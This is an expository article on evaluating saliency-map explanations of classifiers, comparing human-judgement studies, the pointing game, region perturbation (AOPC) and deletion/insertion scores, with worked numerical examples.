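# Evaluating saliency explanations by the classifier's response instead of human judgement

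## What a saliency map claims and how people have judged it

A saliency map gives each pixel, region or word of an input a number for its importance to one decision by a classifier. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "cow" or "sheep". Researchers usually display the numbers as a coloured overlay on a photograph or as shading behind the words of a text. They use the maps to learn what the model relied on, which they can't read directly from its millions of internal weights. Dozens of procedures for producing such maps, called attribution methods, exist and often disagree, so researchers need a way to tell good maps from bad ones. People usually judged the maps themselves, but since 2015 researchers have also used perturbation tests. These tests change parts of the input according to the map, run the classifier again and measure how far its output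 moves, without anyone having to look at the map. The meaning of a good score depends on what a map is supposed to show and on what people were measuring when they judged maps themselves.

### One photograph, two maps

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) begins with a photograph of several sheep, one of them black. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labelled the photograph as containing both sheep and a cow. Such a classifier outputs a class score, usually a probability, for each of its classes. Each saliency map explains one class score, so the photograph has one map for "sheep" and another for "cow". The "sheep" map was high on the white animals, and the "cow" map was high on the black one. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contained few black sheep.

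The "cow" map is therefore a claim that this region raised the classifier's cow score and that the rest of the picture contributed little. Since the picture contains no cow, the map cannot be a claim about where one is.

Attribution methods arrive at such claims by different routes. The oldest of those that matter here uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the class score near a given image I₀ by a linear function,

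S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b,

where w is the derivative of the score with respect to the image at I₀. The size of each element of w is the saliency of the corresponding pixel, so the map marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works deeper in the network, where each of many feature maps records on a coarse grid where some visual feature occurs. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the output and passes it back layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every pixel holds a share. Positive shares count as evidence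 for the class and negative shares as evidence against it.

Gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP all need access to the network's internals. Three other methods need only its inputs and outputs:

- Occlusion slides a grey square across the image and records how the output changes at each position. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to ask whether a model had located the object or was using the surroundings.
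- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, samples many altered versions of the input and fits a simple model that imitates the classifier in that neighbourhood. For images, the simple model's weights on patches of similar pixels form the map.
- RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, dims random parts of the image thousands of times (8,000 for ResNet50). A pixel's importance is the average class score over the masks that left it visible.

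*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places these three among 26 methods that work by simulating the removal of parts of the input.

Changing a pixel slightly and removing a whole region are different interventions, so they produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which map is correct, because each method makes its own assumptions about what importance means and what a missing feature looks like. This is a good reason not to expect one true map, but a map can still be plainly wrong about a classifier, and evaluation has to catch such errors.

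### Faithful, plausible, useful

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on. It labels an image of a cow in a meadow "cow". One attribution method produces a map that highlights the grass, and another produces a map that highlights the cow. Most people would find the first map absurd and immediately accept the second, although only the first is correct.

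Faithfulness is how accurately a saliency map shows what the classifier relied on, and plausibility is how well the map matches what a person would consider important. The grass map is faithful and the cow map is plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that many papers conflate the two and that most never name the one they are assessing. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible case.

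A third property, usefulness, is how much a map improves a person's performance on a stated task. A developer checking whether the cow classifier will work on a beach needs the grass map, while someone who only wants to spot the animals quickly is better off with the cow map. Selvaraju and colleagues report a real case like the developer's, in which they trained a classifier on image-search results to tell doctors from nurses. In those images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hairstyles. They then added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, keeping the number of images per class the same, and test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. Although hair is an implausible sign of a nurse, the maps were useful because they were apparently faithful.

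An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust decisions with odd-looking highlights, and they perform better. Yet every map is unfaithful, because the highlights are random and don't show what the classifier relied on.

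Faithfulness is the hardest of the three properties to measure, because nobody can directly observe what a classifier relied on. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Looking, rating and doing a task

The easiest way to judge a saliency map is to look at it. A paper prints a few examples, and the reader checks whether the bright areas fall on something sensible. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that 33% offered only such anecdotal evidence, while 58% applied some quantitative evaluation. When a map seems wrong, the viewer cannot tell by looking whether the attribution method or the classifier has failed. Someone who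 saw the grass map without knowing that the classifier relied on grass would probably blame the method.

Ratings quantify the same impression. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhay and colleagues (2017) showed 13 people with no knowledge of the field pairs of maps for 250 images, one from Grad-CAM and one from their own variant, and asked which better described the object in the image. Their variant won by 109.69 to 56.08, with the remaining cases even, and they reported this as greater trust in the classifier. But because the question was about the object, people would prefer the cow map to the grass map whatever the classifier had done. The result therefore measures plausibility.

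A rating is more informative when it can be checked against a right answer. Selvaraju and colleagues used two classifiers, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, and images that both classified correctly. They asked 54 online workers to judge from the maps alone which classifier was more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. Workers favoured VGG-16 by 1.27 with Grad-CAM's sharpened variant and by 1.00 with an older gradient method. Both methods therefore helped workers identify the better classifier, with a modest difference between them.

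The last step is to give people a task and count their successes. In another of the *Grad-CAM* experiments, 43 workers saw a map made for one of the two objects in a photograph and had to name the object. They were right 61.23% of the time with the sharpened Grad-CAM maps and 44.44% with the older method; guessing would be right half the time. Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts with LIME explanations could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. Tasks like these measure usefulness, but plausibility can still affect the results. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful map would show only the grass, and a worker who saw it probably wouldn't answer "cow", so the map would count as a failure. Later experiments have tested whether maps help people with harder tasks, and whether automatic scores predict that help.

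### The pointing game

People can also give their judgement beforehand through human annotation, marking the object or the evidence with a box, outline or highlighted passage. Image collections contain many such annotations, made for training object detectors, and researchers reuse them to check saliency maps against. For text, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) notes that plausibility is often scored by how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators.

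The best-known test of this sort for images is the pointing game of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. A program takes an image that contains, say, a cow, computes the map for "cow" and finds the map's single highest point. If the point lies on an annotated cow, the program counts a hit, and otherwise a miss. For each class,

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses),

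and the final score is the average over classes. If the highest point falls on a cow in 40 of 50 cow photographs, the accuracy for cows is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues widened each annotated region by 15 pixels, so as not to penalise methods with very coarse maps.

The study also included a baseline that ignores the classifier and always points at the centre of the image. On PASCAL VOC07, a collection of everyday photographs, this baseline scored 69.5%, while LRP scored 68.1% on one of the networks tested. On COCO, whose images are more crowded, the baseline scored only 27.7%. The best method in the study scored 85.1% on VOC07 and 53.8% on COCO. Much of a high score on VOC07 can therefore come from photographers putting their subject in the middle, so the score means little until the baseline's score is subtracted.

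The pointing game is scored automatically, so a computer can handle the roughly 116,000 maps that the COCO images required. It still depends on people, because the answer key came from annotators who recorded where objects are and knew nothing of the classifier. On the classifier that recognises cows by grass, a perfectly faithful method would score close to zero, while a method that simply outlined cows would score close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in which their network's map for "sink" highlighted the faucet, since the two often appear together. They listed this as a failure, but if the network did recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was correct.

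Petsiuk and colleagues, who also report pointing-game scores, write that a good map should score well if the classifier has learned to rely on objects. The game is fair only under that condition, but the map was supposed to show whether the classifier relies on objects in the first place.

The game is still in use. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grad-CAM scores 89.0% on VOC photographs, where the object fills 44.4% of the image on average, and 19.9% on brain scans, where the tumour fills a few per cent. Size explains part of that gap, but the paper's own method hit 75.1% of meningiomas and only 23.6% of gliomas, two kinds of tumour that take up similar areas in the scans. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue, and the classifier may be using swelling outside the annotated outline. If so, many of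 the misses are faithful maps rather than errors, but the score is the same in either case.

### Three kinds of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations by the role people play in them. Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and the researcher compares the benefit with that of explanations written by other people. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores some formal property as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model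 being evaluated. They also accepted it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

The *Grad-CAM* and *Grad-CAM++* studies with online workers and volunteers are human-grounded. The pointing game counts as functionally-grounded because it has no participants, although it depends on annotation. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) likewise did not count a comparison with human labels as human validation. By that standard they found 128 validated papers among 18,254, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because their search covered only titles and abstracts and its terms did not include the common phrase "user study". They also cite the review by Nauta and colleagues as finding that one paper in five evaluated with users. Even so, most researchers had not met Doshi-Velez and Kim's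 condition.

How much that matters depends on what the proxy is meant to measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something in understandable terms to a human, so under their definition a test without people is a substitute for a test with them. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement of a map measures its plausibility and should play no part in assessing faithfulness, even where participants are easy to find. These positions are compatible because interpretability and faithfulness are different properties. A researcher needs a user study to support a perturbation score offered as evidence that a map will help a doctor, but not one offered as evidence that the map is faithful.

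## Region perturbation and the case for leaving people out

Closing the gaps on the left side of a handwritten 3 turns it into an 8. A classifier that tells the two digits apart has to take account of the blank paper in those gaps, so a faithful saliency map should mark pixels there. Bach and colleagues found such pixels in the maps that LRP produced for a digit classifier. They changed the pixels and checked what happened to the classifier's output. Scoring the maps against the outline of the digit, as the pointing game does with objects, would have counted those pixels as errors.

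### Flipping the pixels of a digit

Bach and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits in which almost every pixel is either black or white. If white is −1 and black is 1, multiplying a pixel by −1 gives its opposite. Pixel flipping does this to one pixel after another, in the saliency map's order, and records the class score along the way. They applied it to a network with 99.2% accuracy, mainly on the 1,011 threes and 983 fours among the test images.

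One experiment flipped only blank pixels, starting with those LRP scored highest. The score for the correct digit fell fast and the threes turned into eights, so the classifier relied on those blank areas. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels wherever they lay also produced a steep fall. Flipping the pixels with LRP scores closest to zero lowered the class score only very slowly, so the steep falls came from the choice of pixels and not from flipping as such.

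Bach and colleagues also tested the negative values in LRP maps. They took maps of the evidence for and against "8" in images of a 3, and flipped the most negative pixels first. When an intermediate share of the pixels had been flipped, the classifier classified the threes as eights. The same procedure raised the "9" score of fours only moderately, because the flipped pixels formed a noisy blob on top of a stick, which doesn't look much like a 9.

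Bach and colleagues conceded that digits gave their method a mild advantage. Classifiers learn digits well, and people and machines probably use more similar evidence for digits than for natural scenes. Flipping also has no obvious equivalent in a photograph, where most pixels are neither black nor white. They noted that a grey box might hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

### From digits to photographs

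Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to colour images by using random values as the replacement. Their procedure, region perturbation, works as follows:

1. The saliency map ranks the regions of an image from most to least relevant.
2. A program replaces every pixel in the top region with a random value, with all values equally likely.
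3. The classifier runs on the altered image, and the program records the class score.
4. The program moves on to the next region, leaving the earlier replacements in place, and stops after L regions.

If the map is good, the class score should drop early. Samek and colleagues summarise the drop by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩, summed over k = 0, 1, …, L.

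Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, f is the class score, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher AOPC is better.

A saliency map gets a higher AOPC when it ranks the most important regions first. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a cow score of 0.9, and replacing three regions in the order one map ranks them lowers the score to 0.5, 0.2 and then 0.1. Including the starting point, the drops from 0.9 are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.475. If a second map ranks the same regions in reverse, the score falls to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.1, and the average drop is only 0.3, although the final score is the same.

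However, AOPC depends only on how a map ranks the regions, not on the size of its values. Two maps that rank the regions identically get the same AOPC, even if one gives nearly all the importance to a single region and the other spreads it almost evenly.

Samek and colleagues compared gradient maps, LRP and deconvolution, an earlier technique by Zeiler and Fergus that sends a network's signals backwards through its filters to the image. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections. SUN397 and MIT Places contain scenes, and a classifier trained on MIT Places handled both. ILSVRC2012 contains mostly objects and had its own classifier. Each region was a 9×9-pixel square, or 0.157% of the image, and they replaced the first 100 regions, or 15.7%. They repeated the process ten times because the replacements were random. Each map explained the class that the classifier had predicted, so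 the test needed no human labels. A random ranking of the regions was the baseline.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second, clearly above the random ranking, and gradient maps came last. The lead over the random ranking was much larger on ILSVRC2012 than on the scene images. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so random squares destroy some of it too. A small lead over the random ranking therefore doesn't necessarily mean the maps are poor.

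On SUN397, the gradient maps did worse than the random ranking. On MIT Places, the same classifier's gradient maps were clearly better than random, at least over the first replacements. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier having been trained on MIT Places. The SUN397 photographs were unlike anything in that dataset, so the gradients described how the score varies in a part of image space that training had hardly shaped. This is plausible, but they ran no separate experiment to confirm it. The explanation also raises a difficulty for the test, because a photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise is unlike the training data too.

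In a last experiment, Samek and colleagues measured AOPC at successive stages of training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and found that it rose along with the classifier's accuracy. They suggested that AOPC might help to judge a classifier without labelled test images. However, *Normalized AOPC* (2024) warns that AOPC can mislead when researchers compare different models, because a model that relies on few features loses its class score after fewer removals. Its maps then score better even if they are no more accurate. AOPC is more reliable for comparing several maps of one classifier, as in the main experiment.

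### A test from the winner's authors

Bach and Binder, who were first and second author on the paper that introduced LRP, also co-wrote the paper that proposed the test LRP won. Samek and colleagues anticipated the suspicion of bias. They said the test assumes only that a good map ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, and doesn't use LRP's own rule that total relevance must stay constant. They used other researchers' classifiers unmodified and took the LRP settings from the earlier paper without tuning them. They also argued that the set-up put LRP at a slight disadvantage, because LRP was designed for two-class problems in which a score of zero means complete uncertainty, while the classifiers in the experiment had many classes and no such zero point.

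These answers make it unlikely that the authors tilted the experiment, but they don't make the test neutral between the methods. Samek and colleagues count a region as highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the class score. LRP is meant to find something close to this, namely what in the image supports the class. A gradient map measures the effect of very slight changes in exactly the right direction, which Samek and colleagues themselves call a slightly different problem. Their definition of relevance therefore accounts for part of the gradient maps' poorer results. The experiment is good evidence that gradient maps are a poor guide to the regions a classifier cannot do without, but not that they misreport gradients.

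### Whose view a map should show

Samek and colleagues chose not to imitate human judgement because they wanted to know how relevant a map was to the classifier's decision. When Petsiuk and colleagues introduced RISE in 2018, they also argued that leaving people out makes an evaluation truer to how the classifier makes decisions, frees it from human bias, and saves time and resources. The evidence for these three claims differs in strength.

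The claim about the classifier's view follows almost directly from the definition of faithfulness. The faithful map of the cow classifier marks the grass, so it does badly in any comparison with human annotation.

Conversely, a map can score well against human annotation without containing any information about the classifier. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) ran the pointing game on 200 images for a detector of AI-generated pictures. An edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, scored 0.650. The best attribution method among those that returned a map for every image scored 0.605, and always pointing at the centre scored 0.560. The paper puts this down to the dataset, not the attribution methods, which is a reason to distrust the pointing game on such data.

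The claim rules out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, but it doesn't establish that AOPC is a good one. When squares of noise cover part of a photograph, the new class score measures the classifier's response to the altered photograph. It also shows what the classifier relied on in the original only if covering a region with noise is close enough to removing it.

Samek and colleagues also used a criterion that does not depend on the classifier's response. They wanted good maps to be as sparse and as free of randomness as possible, and they measured this by the size of the compressed image file. On SUN397, LRP maps averaged 154 kilobytes in PNG format, deconvolution maps 166 and gradient maps 183. The order was the same as for AOPC, which they took as further support for LRP. However, they had also written that the evidence for a class need not be confined to one place. If a classifier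 uses evidence from all over an image, a sparse map of its decision is easier to read but leaves most of that evidence out.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) describes a case in which the sharper maps were less faithful. On 200 test images of hand signs, Grad-CAM++ marked compact areas around the fingers, while Grad-CAM marked the whole hand and a little beyond it. Grad-CAM did better on every faithfulness measure. When the researchers masked everything outside the area Grad-CAM++ had marked, the classifier's confidence fell by 97.40% on average. They attribute this to the classifier using context that the compact maps left out. Heavy masking also produces a very unusual image, which may account for some of the fall.

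### What people reward

The claim about bias is that people prefer maps that match their expectations, and that removing people from the evaluation removes this bias. The first part was initially argued without data. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People understand and trust a model more readily when it fits their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, users can rate an explanation more highly for matching them, even though it is less faithful to the model. Herman added that publication would strengthen the effect, because researchers imitate the methods with the best results. A whole field could therefore drift towards persuasive explanations without anyone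 deciding that it should.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested such expectations. They told 60 students that a computer system was sorting photographs of cats and dogs. There was no real classifier, and the researchers had fixed the system's accuracy at 70% or 95% and drawn the highlights by hand. One group saw highlights on telling features such as ears, snouts and paws, a second saw them mostly on the background or on nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw none. After 40 photographs, the students predicted whether the system would classify each of 50 new ones correctly.

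The students who had seen background highlights expected significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups, although at each accuracy level all groups had watched the system succeed equally often. They also rated the highlights lower, but this is less informative because the researchers had used a pilot study to choose highlights that people would rate this way. Highlights on the animal did not make students expect fewer mistakes than the group without highlights did, so the bias in this experiment only worked against strange maps. Nourani and colleagues note that background highlights could be perfectly accurate about a real classifier.

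People show the same preference with maps from real classifiers. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), participants compared maps from three versions of a classifier: one with ordinary training, one trained on images altered to mislead it, and one that combined such training with a smoothing step inside the network. Average trust ratings were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, and 58% of participants found the third version's maps the most comprehensible. One participant praised a map because it "better matches the object", while others called the first version's maps too noisy. But each version's maps described a different classifier. The noisy maps may have accurately shown that the first version used scattered pixels, and participants had no way to check.

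A study on text, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), more cleanly separates how much people like an explanation from how much it tells them about the model. It showed 136 participants the answers of a question-answering model. Depending on the group, the highlights shown with the answers came from an attribution method or from other people, who had marked the passages they found relevant. The human highlights could contain no information about how the model worked, yet participants found them more helpful than the machine-made ones. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust. But the group that saw its maps scored highest on the task, which was to judge whether the answers were right.

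That last result should be interpreted cautiously, because the differences in task scores between groups were not significant. Half of the model's answers were also wrong by design, which gave an advantage to participants who distrusted it. The ratings are more informative. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people approve of a map when it matches their own sense of what is relevant, and they call this explanation confirmation bias.

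### Fifty people and a caption

All these studies measured what people like. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could learn a fact about a classifier from its saliency maps. They built a collection of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a one-word caption across the bottom of each. In one version, the caption always named the right class. In others, a fixed share of the photographs, up to all of them, had a random word instead. They trained four networks, each on a different version. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

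Kim and colleagues removed the captions and tested the networks again to find out whether each had learned to use the picture or the caption. Accuracy would drop only if a network had relied on the caption. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers the result varied with the reliability of the captions. The researchers could then compare people's readings of the saliency maps with an approximately correct answer.

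They then recruited 50 online workers and showed each one maps from either the network with fully reliable captions or the network with random captions. The maps came from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and stated how confident they were.

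The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they saw no significant difference or picked the wrong one. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Someone who looks at saliency maps this way therefore doesn't realize that they have learned almost nothing about a fairly simple question.

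This result is poor evidence of bias, though people often cite results like it for that purpose. Workers following their expectations would have credited the picture of the cab, and they would have been correct. Instead, when the network had been trained on reliable captions, they judged the caption to be more important. They may have been responding to bright marks around the letters. The experiment also doesn't show whether the maps or the readers were at fault, because nobody measured the faithfulness of the maps separately. However, whenever one of the two methods led workers to the right answer, the other did not, which suggests that the maps were at fault.

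The studies give good reason not to use ratings as a measure of faithfulness, but less reason to leave people out of research on saliency maps altogether. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with people, reports that maps can make people agree with a system more often without making them more accurate, which only such experiments could have revealed.

### Hours and dollars

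Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, preferred automatic tests for large collections of images because human participants are costly and hard to standardise. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes human evaluation as slow and expensive, but the only figure it gives is a median wage of about $2 an hour on Amazon's platform for online workers in 2017, which is weak evidence of high cost.

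Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores to run two configurations of their test, or about 18 hours for each. They chose 5,040 images to balance a representative sample against computing time. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured the usefulness of saliency maps with 1,150 online participants. They put the cost of evaluating one method in one scenario at $50. Each condition had 30 participants, who received $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. Each condition therefore took two and a half to four hours of human time, much less than the 18 hours of computing for one configuration of Samek's test.

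Neither total is a good guide to how long a researcher has to wait, because hardware has become far faster since 2015 and participants can work in parallel. The two tests also measure different properties, since AOPC is meant to measure faithfulness. But the figures show that a study with lay participants does not inherently take much time, and that an automatic test does take some.

Automatic evaluation saves the most when it is repeated. A researcher can compare 200 settings of an attribution method by leaving a computer running. At the rates of Colin and colleagues, the same comparison with people in one scenario would cost $10,000 and require 6,000 participants, because each setting needs new people who haven't already learned how the classifier behaves. A program run again with the same random numbers also gives the same AOPC, whereas a second group of people may give different answers.

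Human evaluation costs even more when the participants need expertise. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* gives the example of a classifier that recognises bullmastiffs, a breed of dog. Participants who know little about dogs may rate a map highly even if it marks features common to all dogs and misses the ones specific to the breed. For a medical classifier, the participants would have to be doctors, and $1.40 would not be enough to pay them.

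### The choices that stay with people

The second part of the claim about bias was that an evaluation without people is objective. Researchers still decide what AOPC measures, even though no participant influences it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) break such tests down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the map's favour, and how to combine the results. AOPC removes the top-ranked regions from images, counts a fall in the class score in the map's favour, and averages the results. Two tests that make different choices can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing a test is not a neutral decision about measurement.

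*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that perturbation tests are sensitive to the size of the regions, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the score of the predicted class or the true one. The choice of class matters most when the classifier is wrong. If it labels a black sheep as a cow, removing the sheep should lower the cow score but may not lower the sheep score, which was probably already low. A researcher who tracks the true class would then mark down a map that correctly explains the mistake.

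The idea of faithfulness does not determine what should replace the removed pixels, so this is also a matter of judgement, and researchers have made different reasonable choices. Samek and colleagues used random values so that the result would not depend on one specialised way of removing information. Petsiuk and colleagues considered how classifiers react to different replacements, then used a constant colour when removing pixels and a blurred image when restoring them.

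Stopping after 100 regions is another such choice. It leaves 84.3% of the image untouched, so a map could rank all the remaining regions at random without lowering its score. Samek and colleagues accepted this because they cared mainly about the most relevant regions. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, removes features in descending, ascending and random order of relevance. With a good map, the model's score should fall quickly in descending order and slowly in ascending order. The area between those two curves therefore also shows whether the map gives low ranks to the features the model doesn't need.

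The law sometimes narrows the choice of replacement values. Lenders in the United States must state the principal reasons for refusing someone credit, and Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for finding them. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, replacing groups of the applicant's features with those of the profile. The reference profile has the same role as the random colours in Samek and colleagues' test. The official interpretation of the rules accepts comparison with either the average of applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark or the average of all applicants. These comparisons can yield different reasons for the same refusal, and the model's output alone is not enough to decide which one should be used.

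## Deletion and insertion scores

The test by Samek and colleagues only removes parts of the image, and it stops with most of the image intact. Petsiuk and colleagues extended the test in both respects when they introduced RISE. Their deletion score comes from removing pixels in the map's order until none of the image is left. Their insertion score comes from starting with a blurred image and restoring the pixels in the same order. Researchers now commonly use the two scores to compare attribution methods for images, and since 2025 several groups have built methods that target them directly.

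### The two procedures

Both procedures need a classifier, an image, a saliency map that ranks the pixels, and a number N of pixels to change at each step. Deletion works as follows:

1. The classifier runs on the intact image, and a program records the class score.
2. The program sets the N highest-ranked pixels to zero.
3. The classifier runs on the altered image, and the program records the new class score.
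4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with the next N pixels until every pixel is zero.
5. It plots the class score against the fraction of pixels removed and computes the area under the curve. A low area is good.

Insertion uses the same ranking:

1. The program makes a blurred copy of the image, and the classifier runs on the copy.
2. The program gives the N highest-ranked pixels of the copy their original values.
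3. The classifier runs on the altered copy, and the program records the class score.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the copy matches the original.
5. It plots the class score against the fraction of pixels restored and computes the area. A high area is good.

Classifiers usually receive pixel values with an average colour already subtracted, so a value of zero means grey, not black, as *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) notes of Petsiuk and colleagues' implementation. *Poly-CAM* (2022) gives typical settings of 224 steps of 224 pixels each, which exactly cover a 224 by 224 image. Each curve then takes 225 runs of the classifier.

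The deletion area is closely related to AOPC, so insertion is the main new measure. AOPC averages the drops from the starting score, whereas the deletion area averages the score itself. If both used the same steps and replacement and continued until the whole image was replaced, they would rank any two maps of the same image in the same order.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose different replacements for deletion and insertion because the two procedures can fail in different ways. If a program inserts an oval patch of pixels on a plain background, the classifier may label the result a balloon, whatever the pixels show. A blurred canvas makes the edge of the patch less sharp, so this happens less often. It also gave every method a higher insertion score. Deletion uses a constant colour because it removes the patch completely. If the patch is only blurred, a good classifier can fill in what is missing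 from the surroundings and from the coarse shapes that survive blurring, so the class score hardly changes.

The stated aim of deletion is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. This aim is questionable because a plain grey patch adds edges to the image. A map can get a low deletion score because the patches remove evidence for the class or because they create shapes that confuse the classifier, and the area under the curve does not distinguish the two.

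### Four regions of a photograph

Suppose a photograph consists of four equal regions. A holds a cow's head, B its body, C grass and D sky. The classifier gives the photograph a cow score of 0.9. Map 1 ranks the regions A, B, C, D, and map 2 ranks them C, A, B, D. The program changes one region per step and records these class scores:

| Map and procedure | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
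| Map 1, deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2625 |
| Map 2, deletion | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4125 |
| Map 1, insertion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6625 |
| Map 2, insertion | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4875 |

The program joins the points with straight lines and computes the area under them. Each quarter of the image contributes ¼ times the average of the scores before and after that quarter is changed. For map 1 under deletion, the area is ¼ × (0.65 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.2625.

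Map 1 scores better on both tests. Map 2's only error is ranking the grass first, which raises its deletion area by 0.15 and lowers its insertion area by 0.175. Some researchers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number, as *Poly-CAM* proposes. By this measure, map 1 scores 0.4 and map 2 scores 0.075.

The two scores can disagree. A low deletion area means that the classifier needs the top-ranked pixels, and a high insertion area means that those pixels are enough for it. In a photograph of two cows, either cow may be sufficient for the label "cow" and neither necessary. A map that ranks one whole cow first will then score well on insertion and badly on deletion.

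*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that spread-out maps score better on insertion, because they bring back more secondary evidence early, while sharp maps score better on deletion. It uses this to explain why RISE, whose maps are smooth, does so well on insertion. When the paper's own attribution method was tested at several grid sizes, finer grids improved the deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340.

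### RISE against its rivals

Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and explained each image's top-scoring class. On ResNet50, RISE had the lowest deletion area (0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion). It also had the highest insertion area (0.727, compared with 0.694 for LIME, 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.662 for occlusion).

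RISE also had the best deletion and insertion scores with VGG16, though its deletion area of 0.098 was barely below LIME's 0.101. That lead may be due to chance, because RISE uses random masks and its deletion area on VGG16 had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs.

The insertion areas were better on ResNet50, but the deletion areas of all four methods were lower, and so better, on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues nevertheless write that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect of the better classifier. A classifier that gives higher class scores throughout raises both curves, which improves the insertion area and worsens the deletion area even if the maps don't change. Like AOPC, the areas are therefore unreliable for comparing maps of different classifiers.

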